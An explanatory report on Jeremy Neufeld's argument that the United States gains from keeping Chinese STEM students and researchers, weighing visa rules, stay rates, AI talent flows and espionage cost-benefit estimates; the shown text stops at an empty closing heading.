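# Jeremy Neufeld on Chinese STEM students, openness and security

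## Neufeld's position and the rules it concerns

Jeremy Neufeld directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. He argues that the United States can draw scientists and engineers from the whole world, that China can't easily do the same, and that American immigration rules are wasting this advantage. He counts Chinese graduates who give up waiting and leave as part of that waste. He grants that the Chinese government's espionage is a serious risk, but thinks cutting off foreign talent would also endanger national security. He therefore wants the government to manage the risk by vetting people and protecting sensitive information.

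According to his biographical note, Neufeld studied economics at the University of Maryland and worked as an immigration policy analyst at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, before he moved to the Institute for Progress. Much of his writing there is about work visas, particularly the lottery used to allocate them.

Neufeld's fullest statement on China is *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent*, a nineteen-page essay in the April 2024 issue of the journal *Asia Policy*. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) He has no known paper devoted to Chinese students, and most of the essay's evidence is about immigrants of every origin and their share of American patents, of Nobel Prizes and of the staff on defence projects. His main example of a scientist the United States lost, to China's benefit, is Erdal Arikan,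 a Turk whose ideas ended up at the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei.

The essay mentions Chinese nationals in a few places. Neufeld names them, with Indians, as the people who wait longest for permanent residence. He recalls the Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992, through which Congress offered residence to thousands of Chinese nationals after the Tiananmen Square massacre. He also describes the Chinese government's programmes for recruiting scientists from abroad, the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008 and its more secretive successor, Qiming. Anyone who cites the essay in defence of Chinese students is therefore applying a general argument to a particular case, a short step that Neufeld mostly leaves to the reader.

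On March 18, 2026, Neufeld made the general argument to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, at a hearing on labour inflows and an ageing population. *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026) describes China as a competitor for talent but does not mention Chinese students. One of his recommendations there, conditional residence for vetted people from allied countries, would not cover Chinese nationals.

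### From student visa to green card

The testimony gives the clearest account of why student visas matter so much to Neufeld. He calls universities America's "front door" for talent. Visas meant for skilled workers mostly keep people who are already in the country, while the recruiting happens earlier, when someone chooses a graduate school. He reports that 75% of the immigrant founders of high-potential, venture-backed startups first came as students.

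The F-1 is the main US visa for foreign students, and between 350,000 and 400,000 new students enter on it each year. After their degree, they can apply for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work in the United States for one year, or for three if their field is in STEM. By Neufeld's figures, 54% of F-1 graduates enter OPT, and most of the others go home without ever having held an American job. Among STEM graduates, 64% enter OPT.

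OPT gives graduates time to find an employer who will sponsor an H-1B, a temporary work visa for graduate-level jobs. Neufeld says 52% of STEM OPT participants eventually move to an H-1B, which he equates to about one in four international graduates. In 2025 employers registered more than 358,000 candidates for 85,000 places, and the government chose among them by lottery. A new regulation weights the lottery towards senior workers, which Neufeld thinks puts recent graduates of American universities at a relative disadvantage. A separate $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers from abroad does not apply to those who switch from a student visa, which if anything makes the student route more important than it was.

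Universities, unlike most companies, can hire workers on H-1B visas outside the cap, which pushes foreign researchers towards academic posts. Only 7% of foreign-born PhDs work in research jobs at startups, compared with 16% of those born in the United States.

The green card, which grants permanent residence, comes last. The government issues about 120,000 employment-based green cards a year, but fewer than half go to the workers themselves because spouses and children count toward that number. More than a million approved petitions are backlogged. The delay makes graduates, including Chinese graduates, more likely to leave.

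These percentages describe foreign students in general. They probably understate how many Chinese scientists remain, at least among the most highly educated. Burke (2021), in *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent*, found that Chinese nationals with American science doctorates had stayed at rates far above the world average. The order of the steps is the same for every nationality. A student who never gets an F-1 will not be there to apply for OPT or the visas that follow it, so restricting F-1s continues to shrink the research workforce for years.

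### How many Chinese students there are

The standard count of international students in the United States is Open Doors, which the Institute of International Education publishes every November. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) gives 254,458 students from China for the academic year 2025/26, 4% fewer than the year before. Of these, 114,043 were graduate students, 74,594 were undergraduates and 61,545 had graduated and were working on OPT. India sent more students than China, with 339,435.

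The United States had about 370,000 Chinese students in 2019, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Students Reconsider the U.S. as Republicans Threaten Their Visas*. The number has now fallen six years running. *中国赴美留学少了一半* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that undergraduate numbers are half what they were at their peak, while graduate numbers are down about 17%. The share of Chinese students studying business has fallen from 29% to under 11%, and the share studying mathematics and computer science has risen to 23%. The remaining group is smaller but closer to the one Neufeld writes about, people who train for research and technical work.

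No single rule explains the decline, which began with the pandemic and was well under way before most of the measures described below. It is also no longer limited to Chinese students. *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that new enrolment from all countries fell by 15% in the autumn of 2026, based on a survey of 809 institutions. Of those institutions, 95% expected students to consider other countries if Washington restricted OPT. Universities have an interest in saying so, but the answer fits Neufeld's view that people judge the route by where it leads.

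### The measures since 2020

A blanket restriction excludes people by nationality or field of study, while targeted screening assesses each person's affiliations, funding, work and access, and refuses or limits only those who pose a risk. Neufeld's call for vetting clearly belongs with targeted screening. But he is not known to have published a view on any of the measures that follow, and neither the essay nor the testimony mentions a measure that singles out Chinese students.

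The oldest of these rules is *Proclamation 10043* (2020), which the Trump administration issued on May 29, 2020. It suspended the entry of certain Chinese students and researchers on the ground that Beijing was using some of them to acquire sensitive technology for its army. The proclamation exempts undergraduates. For people at graduate level and above, according to UMass (2020) guidance for its campuses, the test is whether they have ever studied at, worked for, done research for or taken money from an entity that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, the policy of putting civilian science to military use. By the autumn of 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation. The Biden administration kept it, and it is still in force.

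Burke doubted that the rule is as targeted as its focus on affiliation makes it look. A degree from the wrong university is enough to bar an applicant who has never worked on a military project. The proclamation does not define "support" for the strategy, and nearly all major Chinese universities, perhaps all, give it some. The rule is best described as a restriction based on institutions that can become a blanket one. Depending on which universities officials count, it could exclude only graduates of a few defence institutes or a large part of China's science graduates.

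In April 2020 the Commerce Department tightened a different kind of control. When a company in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, and the company may need a licence. The department abolished an exemption for civilian employees from China and some other countries. Burke put the usual wait for a licence at six to eight months. The control depends on the employee's nationality, but it restricts access to particular technologies, and the person may stay in the country. It does not cover most university research, so it affects Chinese graduates mainly once they work in industry.

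Much blunter proposals followed in 2025. In March Representative Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Stop CCP Visas Act, which would end student visas for Chinese nationals altogether. The New York Times gave it little chance in the Senate. On May 28 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or in "critical fields". Guerra (2025), in *Op-ed: How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?*, pointed out that the administration had defined neither term and would not say how it meant to. Although a party connection could in principle be part of an individual assessment, a field of study can't. The word "including" also exposed every other Chinese student, so the announcement as worded was a blanket threat.

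Two reactions from that week show that supporters and critics of openness did not split neatly over the plan. The Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group in San Francisco, condemned it on May 30 in *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars* as discrimination by nationality. Burnham (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a security-minded institute, also warned against targeting Chinese students who "pose no clear danger" and contribute to American innovation. He wanted more screening and a revival of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's former campaign against Chinese technology theft.

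Trump himself changed course within two weeks. On June 11, 2025, while announcing a trade understanding with Beijing, he wrote that Chinese students would remain welcome at American universities. In August he spoke of letting in 600,000 of them. That is more than double the number now in the country and well above the peak, so he probably didn't mean it as a forecast. A year later, Heinrichs (2026) objected to the number in *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* and called for deep cuts instead.

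In a televised address in July 2026, Trump accused China of having acquired 220 million American voter files. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, responded with a letter to Rubio. "Every single Chinese student visa needs to be cancelled immediately," she wrote, according to Prokerala's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas*. She also asked him to stop issuing new ones until a review of vetting was complete. This would be a blanket restriction on Chinese students, who have no stated link to the alleged cyber operation against election data. As a letter from one member of Congress, her request has no legal force.

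On July 17, 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a final rule on foreign students. It came closer than any other rule that month to changing students' lives, though it was not aimed at China in particular. Foreign students have long had "duration of status", meaning that they may stay for as long as their course lasts. The rule would have admitted them for four years at most, after which they would have to apply for an extension. It would also have cut the grace period after graduation from 60 days to 30 and limited graduate students' ability to change course or university, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists* (2026). DHS argued that it could not monitor so many visitors, with more than 1.8 million student admissions in 2024.

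In *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, Chen (2026) reported that Beijing called the rule discriminatory. The charge was fair for journalists, since Chinese reporters would have been allowed 90 days and others 240, but the student limit was the same for every nationality. It didn't exclude anyone outright or single anyone out as a risk, so it was neither a blanket restriction in the sense used here nor targeted screening. It would have mostly affected doctoral students, whose degrees usually take more than four years, and graduates hoping for OPT. The first Trump administration had proposed much the same limit. Burke noted at the time that DHS itself expected more than 300,000 extension requests a year, and that the agency handling them already took five and a half months to process each one.

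The rule never took effect. Judge F. Dennis Saylor of the federal district court in Boston blocked it on September 14, the day before it was due to start, and struck it down on November 16. Connolly and Rose (2026), in *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap*, quote his finding that DHS had "not adequately explained" how a discretionary renewal after four years would help it catch fraud, or why that was worth giving up the existing system. The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026) reports that DHS's national security argument did not persuade him either. As of November 18, the department had not said whether it would appeal.

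## How losing Chinese-born researchers could strengthen China

Neufeld's argument begins with China's population, which is about four times that of the United States. When China raises the share of its workforce in STEM by one percentage point, the United States has to raise its own share by four points to add as many people. He made this calculation in *STEM Immigration Is Critical to American National Security*, a 2022 article for the Institute for Progress, and concluded that training more Americans would not be enough. The calculation leaves out how well people are trained and what resources they have. Neufeld notes in the 2024 essay that American papers still have more impact, though Chinese ones are improving.

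Chinese universities awarded 53,400 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022 and American universities awarded 44,700, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026). Relative to population, the United States awards more than three times as many. But foreigners on temporary visas earned 39% of the American doctorates in 2023, and more than a third of the visa holders who earned them in recent years were Chinese. Chinese nationals therefore earn roughly one in seven American doctorates in science and engineering.

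The United States can make up for its smaller population by recruiting abroad. As evidence that China can't match this, Neufeld notes that 57% of the patent-holding inventors who moved between countries from 2000 to 2010 went to the United States, and that more people still leave China than move there. Newer evidence mostly supports his view. *Where China Stands in the Global Race for Talent* (2024), from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, says the country struggles to attract top non-Chinese talent. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, even though China had by then introduced a visa for scientists and was offering lucrative grants.

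Where a departing researcher goes also matters. Suppose that a scientist adds one unit to the strength of whichever country she works in. The American lead over China shrinks by one unit if she leaves the United States for Canada, but by two if she leaves for China, because China also gains a unit. Neufeld doesn't use numbers like these, but he argues that choking off the flow of talent would be bad and that handing it to adversaries would be worse. A scientist may add more than one unit if she also makes her colleagues more productive. Neufeld cites an estimate that immigrant inventors of all origins directly produced 23% of American innovation between 1990 and 2016, or 36% including their effect on American-born collaborators.

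Chinese-born researchers are a special case, though Neufeld does not spell this out, because they are the people China is best able to recruit. An Indian engineer who gives up on a green card will probably go home or to another Western country, whereas a Chinese engineer in the same position may well end up working for China. Losing Chinese-born researchers is therefore likely to set the United States back more relative to China than losing others, but America's recruiting advantage is also weakest with them.

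A researcher who returns to China at 60 may already have done most of her work in the United States. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a "capture effect" in which the United States attracts strong foreign students and keeps many of them through their most productive years.

### Beijing's change of approach

Neufeld's history of Chinese policy suggests that Beijing came to think about talent in much the same way. In the 1980s a movement in China opposed studying overseas, and the government looked for ways to force people to return. The State Education Commission reportedly made university lecturers who qualified for an F-1 student visa accept a J-1 exchange visa instead, which requires many holders to go home afterwards. This approach alienated people and proved unworkable. From about 1992 the government instead supported study abroad and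 encouraged people to return, but left them free to come and go.

As the economy took off in the 2000s, China's efforts to persuade researchers to return became more organised. A fifteen-year science plan in 2006 treated the emigration of scientists and engineers as one of six key issues. The Thousand Talents programme followed in 2008 and recruited mostly returnees. The Chinese authorities stopped promoting it at the end of 2018, after American investigators came to see it as a channel for illicit technology transfer. Qiming, a recruitment programme in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, offers a living subsidy of 500,000 to 1,000,000 yuan, roughly $70,000 to $140,000.

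Thousand Talents may have been less effective at recruiting than its fame suggests. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining*, a 2025 CNN report by McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, cites experts who think professors often took part-time posts in China under the programme and never moved there. Its successor, Qiming, seems aimed more at people who will relocate. A headhunter who recruits for Qiming told CNN that it had held an extra intake in the summer of 2025 only for people from the United States and Europe, which he called unprecedented. China introduced its K visa for young scientists that October. In March 2026 it adopted a five-year plan that includes an immigration system for high-tech talent, as Neufeld told Congress the following week.

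He also quotes Chinese writers who see American immigration policy as an opportunity for China. A white paper from a state-run think tank said American immigration rules had given China "opportunities to bolster its ranks of high-end talent". A government newspaper warned that an expansion of employment-based immigration to the United States "would pose a huge challenge for China". These remarks show what some people in the Chinese system believe, and China's spending on returnees suggests that its leaders agree. That spending doesn't show how much China has gained, because governments sometimes keep funding programmes that don't work.

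### Who stays and who leaves

Most Chinese nationals who earn a science doctorate in the United States stay there. The latest official figures are in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026). In February 2023, 83% of the Chinese nationals who had graduated between 2017 and 2019 were living in the United States, as were 85% of those who had graduated between 2012 and 2014. For all nationalities together, the rates were 73% and 68%, respectively.

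An earlier survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics found a Chinese stay rate of 88% after five years and 81% after ten. The five-year rate has since fallen and the ten-year rate has risen, but neither looks like an exodus. Both sets of figures predate the 2025 visa threats.

Graduates' stated plans are a little more worrying for the United States. The National Science Board reports that the share of Chinese doctoral graduates who intended to stay fell from 82.7% in 2012–15 to 78.7% in 2020–23, while the share among all foreign graduates rose from 73.4% to 76.3%. But the share of Chinese graduates with a definite job or postdoctoral post in the United States rose from 49% to 60%.

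Neufeld's argument depends on American immigration rules being part of the reason some Chinese-born researchers leave. His best evidence on Chinese nationals is a 2020 study by Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie. He reports that it found each year of delay to a green card lowers Chinese graduates' stay rate by more than two percentage points. If each additional year has the same effect, a five-year delay would lower the rate by more than ten points, which is a lot when only 17% of recent doctoral graduates have left. In his testimony Neufeld used a larger figure, more than five points a year, but it comes from a study of foreign doctoral graduates in general.

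Delay can't be the whole explanation. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, attributes the high Chinese stay rates mainly to pay, which was far higher in the United States than in China. If that is right, rising salaries in China could draw people back even if Congress cleared the backlog. The figures above cover only people with doctorates. Neufeld notes that stay rates are much lower for foreign graduates with master's degrees, whom many technical industries need in larger numbers.

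The Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992 provides a natural experiment because Congress offered green cards to some people and not others for political reasons unrelated to their career plans. Neufeld cites a 2012 study by Xiaohuan Lan, which found that a green card made recipients 24% less likely to take a postdoctoral position at a university. He infers that visa rules keep researchers in academic jobs when they would rather work elsewhere.

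That is evidence about how the United States uses the Chinese-born researchers it has. It is not evidence about whether they leave, and it does not settle whether the jobs they took instead did more for American technology. It seems plausible that those jobs did, because companies now do most of the country's research and development.

Recent departures are harder to measure than stay rates because no survey covers them yet. McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 scientists who had left American jobs for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) adds more names, including a Nobel Prize winner. These counts surely miss people, but 85 is small compared with the roughly 13,000 Chinese doctoral graduates from 2017–19 alone who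 were still in the United States in 2023.

CNN's reporters also describe a study that supports the most important step in Neufeld's argument, that China gains when America loses researchers. The Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and his collaborators found in 2023 that departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. Two-thirds of those who left went to China, and the rest went elsewhere.

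Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist, was one of the people who left in those years. He came to the United States as a graduate student in 1989 and became a tenured professor at the University of Maryland. The National Institutes of Health investigated his Chinese research ties, which he says did not conflict with his federal funding. In 2020 he moved to Fudan University in Shanghai. His career fits the idea of a scientist moving from one rival country to the other, but a faster green card is unlikely to have kept him, because suspicion seems to have mattered more in his case than visa delays.

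### Erdal Arikan and polar codes

Neufeld's preferred example is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer. According to the essay, which cites a 2020 Wired article by Steven Levy, Arikan couldn't get a visa after graduating from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had to leave the United States and was "then recruited by Huawei", where his insights helped China dominate 5G mobile networks. The testimony instead cites a Foreign Policy article by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt and no longer mentions recruitment. It says Arikan returned to Turkey and made a breakthrough there that became the foundation of Chinese 5G.

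The breakthrough was a method for sending data reliably over a noisy connection. *Channel polarization* (Arikan, 2008) showed how to combine many copies of a noisy channel so that they act like a new set of channels, most of which are either almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts the data on the good ones. These codes, called polar codes, approach the theoretical limit on how much information a channel can carry, and they need relatively little computation. The essay wrongly calls this a breakthrough in AI.

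The rest of the story has problems too. According to a biography from the IEEE Information Theory Society, Arikan finished his doctorate in 1985, taught at the University of Illinois and joined Bilkent University in Ankara in 1987. Bilkent says he has been on its faculty ever since. When Huawei (2018) announced an award for him, it called him a Turkish professor and described a collaboration between the company and an academic, which is different from recruiting him.

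The dates also contradict a comparison in the testimony. Neufeld says Arikan would be an American citizen today if he had moved under the system in place when Katalin Karikó, the Hungarian-born pioneer of mRNA vaccines, arrived in 1985. But Arikan was in the United States in 1985 and had left by 1987, three years before Congress capped H-1B visas. If he could not get a green card, that happened under the older system that Neufeld presents as a model.

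Keeping Arikan in the United States probably would not have kept polar codes from Huawei. He posted his paper openly in July 2008, and he would most likely have done the same as a professor in Illinois. Huawei saw the paper's potential in 2010 and spent years developing the idea. In 2016 the international body that sets 5G standards adopted polar codes for the control channels of mobile broadband, which are one part of the system. American engineers could read the paper too, and inventors at UC San Diego patented polar coding technology and licensed it to Samsung. Huawei seems to have got ahead by investing early in a public idea, and an American company would have had to make the same early investment wherever Arikan lived.

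Neufeld's point still partly holds. *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (Arikan, 2015) traces polar coding to a puzzle Arikan met during his doctoral work in the 1980s, so an American university helped start a line of research that he finished elsewhere. If he had stayed in the United States, he might have trained American students or founded an American company. Researchers also take skills and unpublished knowledge with them when they move, so an engineer who leaves an American chip company for a Chinese one is a much better example of what Neufeld fears.

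### Chinese-born researchers in AI

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tested the fear of a mass return. They began with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China, which the study uses as a rough sign of origin, and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

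This is good evidence that established Chinese-born AI researchers are not leaving in large numbers, whatever the green card backlog has done to others. But the ten who went to China were unusually influential, so a headcount understates their importance. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at big technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

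A study of people already in the United States in 2019 also can't show who has stopped coming, and that trend favours China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports research by Carnegie China on where the top AI researchers work. China's share rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the United States' share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, mainly because more Chinese researchers were staying at home. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking University and Tsinghua University now top the ranking of institutions.

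A researcher who never comes to the United States affects the balance between the two countries much as one who leaves does, except that the United States gets no work from her at all. Neufeld blames the green card backlog for declining interest among Chinese and Indian students. Sheehan and Zhuang also mention visa trouble and suspicion, but they add a reason that American immigration reform can't do much about, which is that people can now do leading AI research in China, in their own language.

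DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled Silicon Valley in January 2025, shows that China can develop advanced AI with many researchers who never left the country. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 researchers who wrote the company's five main technical papers. They had affiliation data for 201, of whom 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Most of the 49 went back to China, and Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States often acts as an incubator for Chinese AI.

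That conclusion needs care, because DeepSeek is a Chinese employer. Researchers who trained in America and stayed there would not normally be on its papers, so we can't use the sample to estimate what share of Chinese researchers return. The American stays were also mostly short. Of the 49 researchers, 31 spent less than two years in the United States, nine spent two to four years, and nine spent five years or more.

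The figure of 111 matters more. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a later study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution, which argues that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap because China now produces leading researchers who never trained abroad. Neither closing American universities to Chinese students nor offering every Chinese graduate a green card would have stopped most of DeepSeek's team.

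American companies depend heavily on Chinese-born staff. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China, according to Metz and Tan, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. One laboratory's first hires are a small sample, but they illustrate what American companies would lose under a broad exclusion. They don't show where such researchers would go if they had to leave. Metz and Tan also mention Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left the AI company Anthropic partly because he objected to its executives' statements about China. He went to Google, so the United States did not lose him.

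China has built strong AI models even though most of these researchers stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang count some of Moonshot's Kimi models among the best open-source models in the world, and note that many American startups build on Kimi and other Chinese models. In July 2026 the newer Kimi K3 astonished experts, according to an article on the Israeli news site ynet (וולמן, 2026). Yang is therefore a much stronger example for Neufeld than Arikan, although it isn't clear that American visa rules influenced Yang's return. Moonshot also needed money, chips and many other engineers. Chinese AI would probably be even stronger, and American AI weaker, if the 87 who stayed had left too.

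## How Neufeld weighs espionage against the loss of researchers

In the 2024 essay, Neufeld calls the illicit transfer of technology to China a serious risk, and he thinks it is greatest from people with access to classified or sensitive information. He thought Thousand Talents was the most dangerous of China's recruitment programmes for such transfers.

His reply takes up one paragraph and relies on one report, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, wrote for the White House in 2021. He cites it to say that cybercrime is the main way China obtains American trade secrets, and that there is a lack of evidence that foreign-born scientists and engineers are more likely than US-born citizens to spy on weapons systems. Since foreign STEM talent contributes 1.7–1.9% of GDP, he concludes that the benefits of keeping it far outweigh the costs. He compares the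 benefits and costs for foreign talent in general, and not separately for Chinese nationals.

### What the espionage cases show

In *Economic Benefits and Losses from Foreign STEM Talent in the United States*, Crane, Colvin and colleagues (2021) sorted 152 cases from a think tank's list of publicly reported Chinese espionage since 2000 by how the information got out. Hackers accounted for 68 cases, insiders such as employees for 57, and academics for seven. Cybercrime was the most common route, as Neufeld says, but it made up less than half of the total.

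Few of the culprits resembled a foreign student. Most of the insiders were naturalised citizens or permanent residents, and some were born in the United States. The academic cases mainly involved professors accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations, including the American chemist Charles Lieber of Harvard. Crane and colleagues found no reports of foreign bachelor's or master's students stealing trade secrets.

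That helps Neufeld less than it seems to, because some of the insiders may have entered the country on student visas. He defends those visas on the grounds that students later become employees and inventors, so he has to count any later thefts by graduates as well as their patents.

The number of cases is also a poor measure of the damage. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese espionage effort that combines hacking with insider theft and nominal collaboration. ITIF calls insiders "the most damaging vector". INSA, an association for the intelligence industry, thinks China and other adversaries have turned more to human sources as American cyber defences have improved. If so, a ranking based on cases from the past two decades may be out of date.

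Court cases leave out thieves who were never caught and include some people who did nothing wrong. ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* describes the failed prosecution of Feng Tao, a University of Kansas chemist who borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars to pay his lawyers. Crane and colleagues cite a study of economic espionage cases, which found that prosecutors never proved a serious crime against 21% of China-born defendants, compared with 11% of defendants from the United States, Europe and the rest of North America.

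Neufeld's point about weapons is accurate as worded, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the risks are equal. Crane and colleagues wrote that they were "unable to determine" whether foreign-born STEM workers were more likely to steal weapons secrets, because they could not see the full range of known cases. Only US citizens with security clearances have access to classified designs, so the comparison would be between naturalised and native-born citizens. That comparison has almost no bearing on a Chinese doctoral student in a university AI laboratory, where the work is usually unclassified.

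A broader count by the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, is less reassuring. In it, 59.9% of the spies identified on American soil between 1990 and 2019 were foreign-born, far above the foreign-born share of the population. People born in China made up 12.4%. But the list includes people who sold weapons to Mexican drug cartels, so it doesn't measure espionage by scientists either.

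### How the benefits came out ahead

Crane and colleagues compared costs and benefits by estimating what one foreign worker is worth to the American economy on average. They multiplied the value of each path the worker might take by the probability of that path and added up the results.

In the worked example, a worker produces about $419,000 over three years and has an 83% chance of staying for three more, the rate for Chinese doctoral graduates, so the expected value of the work is about $766,000. A 17% chance that the worker goes home with know-how valued at $950,000 subtracts $162,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the worker is a thief who takes a secret worth $57.5 million in each three-year period subtracts another $105,000. The expected net gain to the United States is about $500,000.

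In this example, a scientist who leaves lawfully costs more than theft does, which fits Neufeld's priorities. But the $950,000 is only what Chinese talent programmes offered recruits in pay and research money. Crane and colleagues concede that China's gain from a returning scientist may not equal America's loss.

The theft rate is an even rougher guess. It comes from a 2018 remark by William Evanina, then a senior counterintelligence official, that 99.9% of Chinese students were in the country legitimately. Crane and colleagues could not corroborate the number and thought he probably meant it as an illustration. They also applied it to workers because they had no better figure. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Foreign-Born STEM Talent* (2023), a two-page summary of the work, describes the assumed likelihood of theft as a maximum, but the full report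 gives no grounds for that description.

The important question is how wrong the guess could be before the answer changed. In the worked example, benefits and costs balance if 0.57% of workers are thieves. Under the least favourable assumptions, the threshold is 0.26% for workers and 0.46% for doctoral students. If a stolen secret costs only $420,000, the median restitution that courts ordered, more than a third of workers would have to be thieves for costs to match benefits.

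The rate of known cases is far below even the lowest of these thresholds. Crane and colleagues estimate that about 300,000 Chinese-born people work in STEM in the United States. One thief in a thousand would mean about 300 thefts every three years, but the 57 insider cases in twenty years average only eight or nine every three years. Even if 97% of thefts went undetected, the rate would be no higher than the one they assumed. For ordinary trade secrets, this is good evidence in Neufeld's favor.

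The comparison depends on how much a theft costs. A private commission on intellectual property put American losses from stolen trade secrets, to all countries, at $180 billion to $540 billion a year. Crane and colleagues relied on a government survey of companies, which put losses to China at $0.2 billion to $2.4 billion in 2009. They argue that the larger estimates confuse the cost of developing a technology with the loss from its theft, because the owner can still use a stolen technology and loses money only if someone else uses it to compete. Two scientists pleaded guilty to stealing secrets that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had spent $1 billion developing, yet the judge was not convinced that the company had lost anything. The survey is old, though, and theft has grown since.

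The figure of 1.7–1.9% of GDP is less useful to Neufeld than it sounds, because it is the total pay of all foreign-born STEM workers, including citizens, and much of that benefit goes to the workers themselves. Crane and colleagues estimate that these workers contributed $43 billion through innovation in 2019, or 0.2% of GDP, which is much smaller but closer to what Neufeld cares about.

### Transfer that breaks no law

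Neufeld's evidence is mainly about crimes, such as stealing trade secrets or lying to an American grant agency about Chinese funding. But the strongest security argument is about knowledge that reaches China legally, as it usually does when researchers publish with colleagues in Beijing or graduates go home with the skills they learned during a doctorate.

Stoff (2025) made that case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025, in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff*. He had spent 18 years in the federal government, much of it studying how China acquires technology, and resigned in 2021 out of frustration. He was criticising the government and universities, not replying to Neufeld. He called it "misleading and misguided" for officials to say that China steals secrets from academia. He argued that China often doesn't need to steal them, so a count of prosecutions misses most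 of the problem.

Stoff describes a state effort to recruit experts after they have gained experience abroad. Many never move back and instead "serve in place", keeping their American posts while working for Chinese institutions. Some steer American-funded projects towards Chinese priorities or turn the results into patents for use in China. Others influence which Chinese doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers a laboratory takes on.

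Stoff therefore thinks it "too simplistic" to treat high stay rates as proof that the United States benefits. Neufeld's argument has a gap here, because it counts a researcher who stays as an American gain. A researcher who serves China from the United States may add as much to China's strength as to America's. Even so, the United States would be worse off if she left and did all her work in China. Stoff objects to encouraging people to stay "with no corresponding protections", and Neufeld also wants protections.

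Stoff says universities provide few of them. Since the 1980s, American policy has placed almost no restrictions on research meant for open publication. When he testified, only NASA and Defense Department funding came with limits on collaboration with Chinese institutions. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must run a research security programme, but the rule sets no standard for its quality. Stoff thinks universities put revenue first, though he accepts that most lack the language skills and expertise to investigate Chinese partners.

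As evidence of their laxity, Stoff counted 9,398 papers that researchers at American institutions co-wrote with researchers at Chinese military institutions between 2019 and January 2025. The Chinese army's general hospital accounts for 1,526 of them, many presumably on ordinary medicine, and Stoff says the count is not a precise measure of malign influence. *Fox in the Henhouse*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, is more worrying because it describes Pentagon-funded work with Chinese defence-linked institutions on hypersonics, quantum sensing and AI. But co-authors in China don't need American visas, so these papers are a better argument for restricting collaborations than for turning away students.

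Crane and colleagues, whose work is Neufeld's main source, tried to estimate the harm from legal transfer and gave up. They judged that returning scientists had generally mattered less to China's industrial rise than imported machinery, foreign investment and a huge home market. Yet they say that returnees from the United States were crucial to Taiwan's chip industry and South Korea's electronics industry, and that know-how matters most when an industry is new. Past experience with steel or cars is therefore a poor guide to AI. They say the effect is unknown for technologies with military uses.

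A ban on Chinese students might not stop much of this transfer. Zwetsloot (2020) points out in *US–China STEM Talent "Decoupling"* that much advanced research happens outside the United States, so American restrictions would mainly move the problem elsewhere unless allies helped. He also notes that most known cases of concern involve fairly senior scholars, although the policy debate focuses on students.

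### What losing graduates would cost

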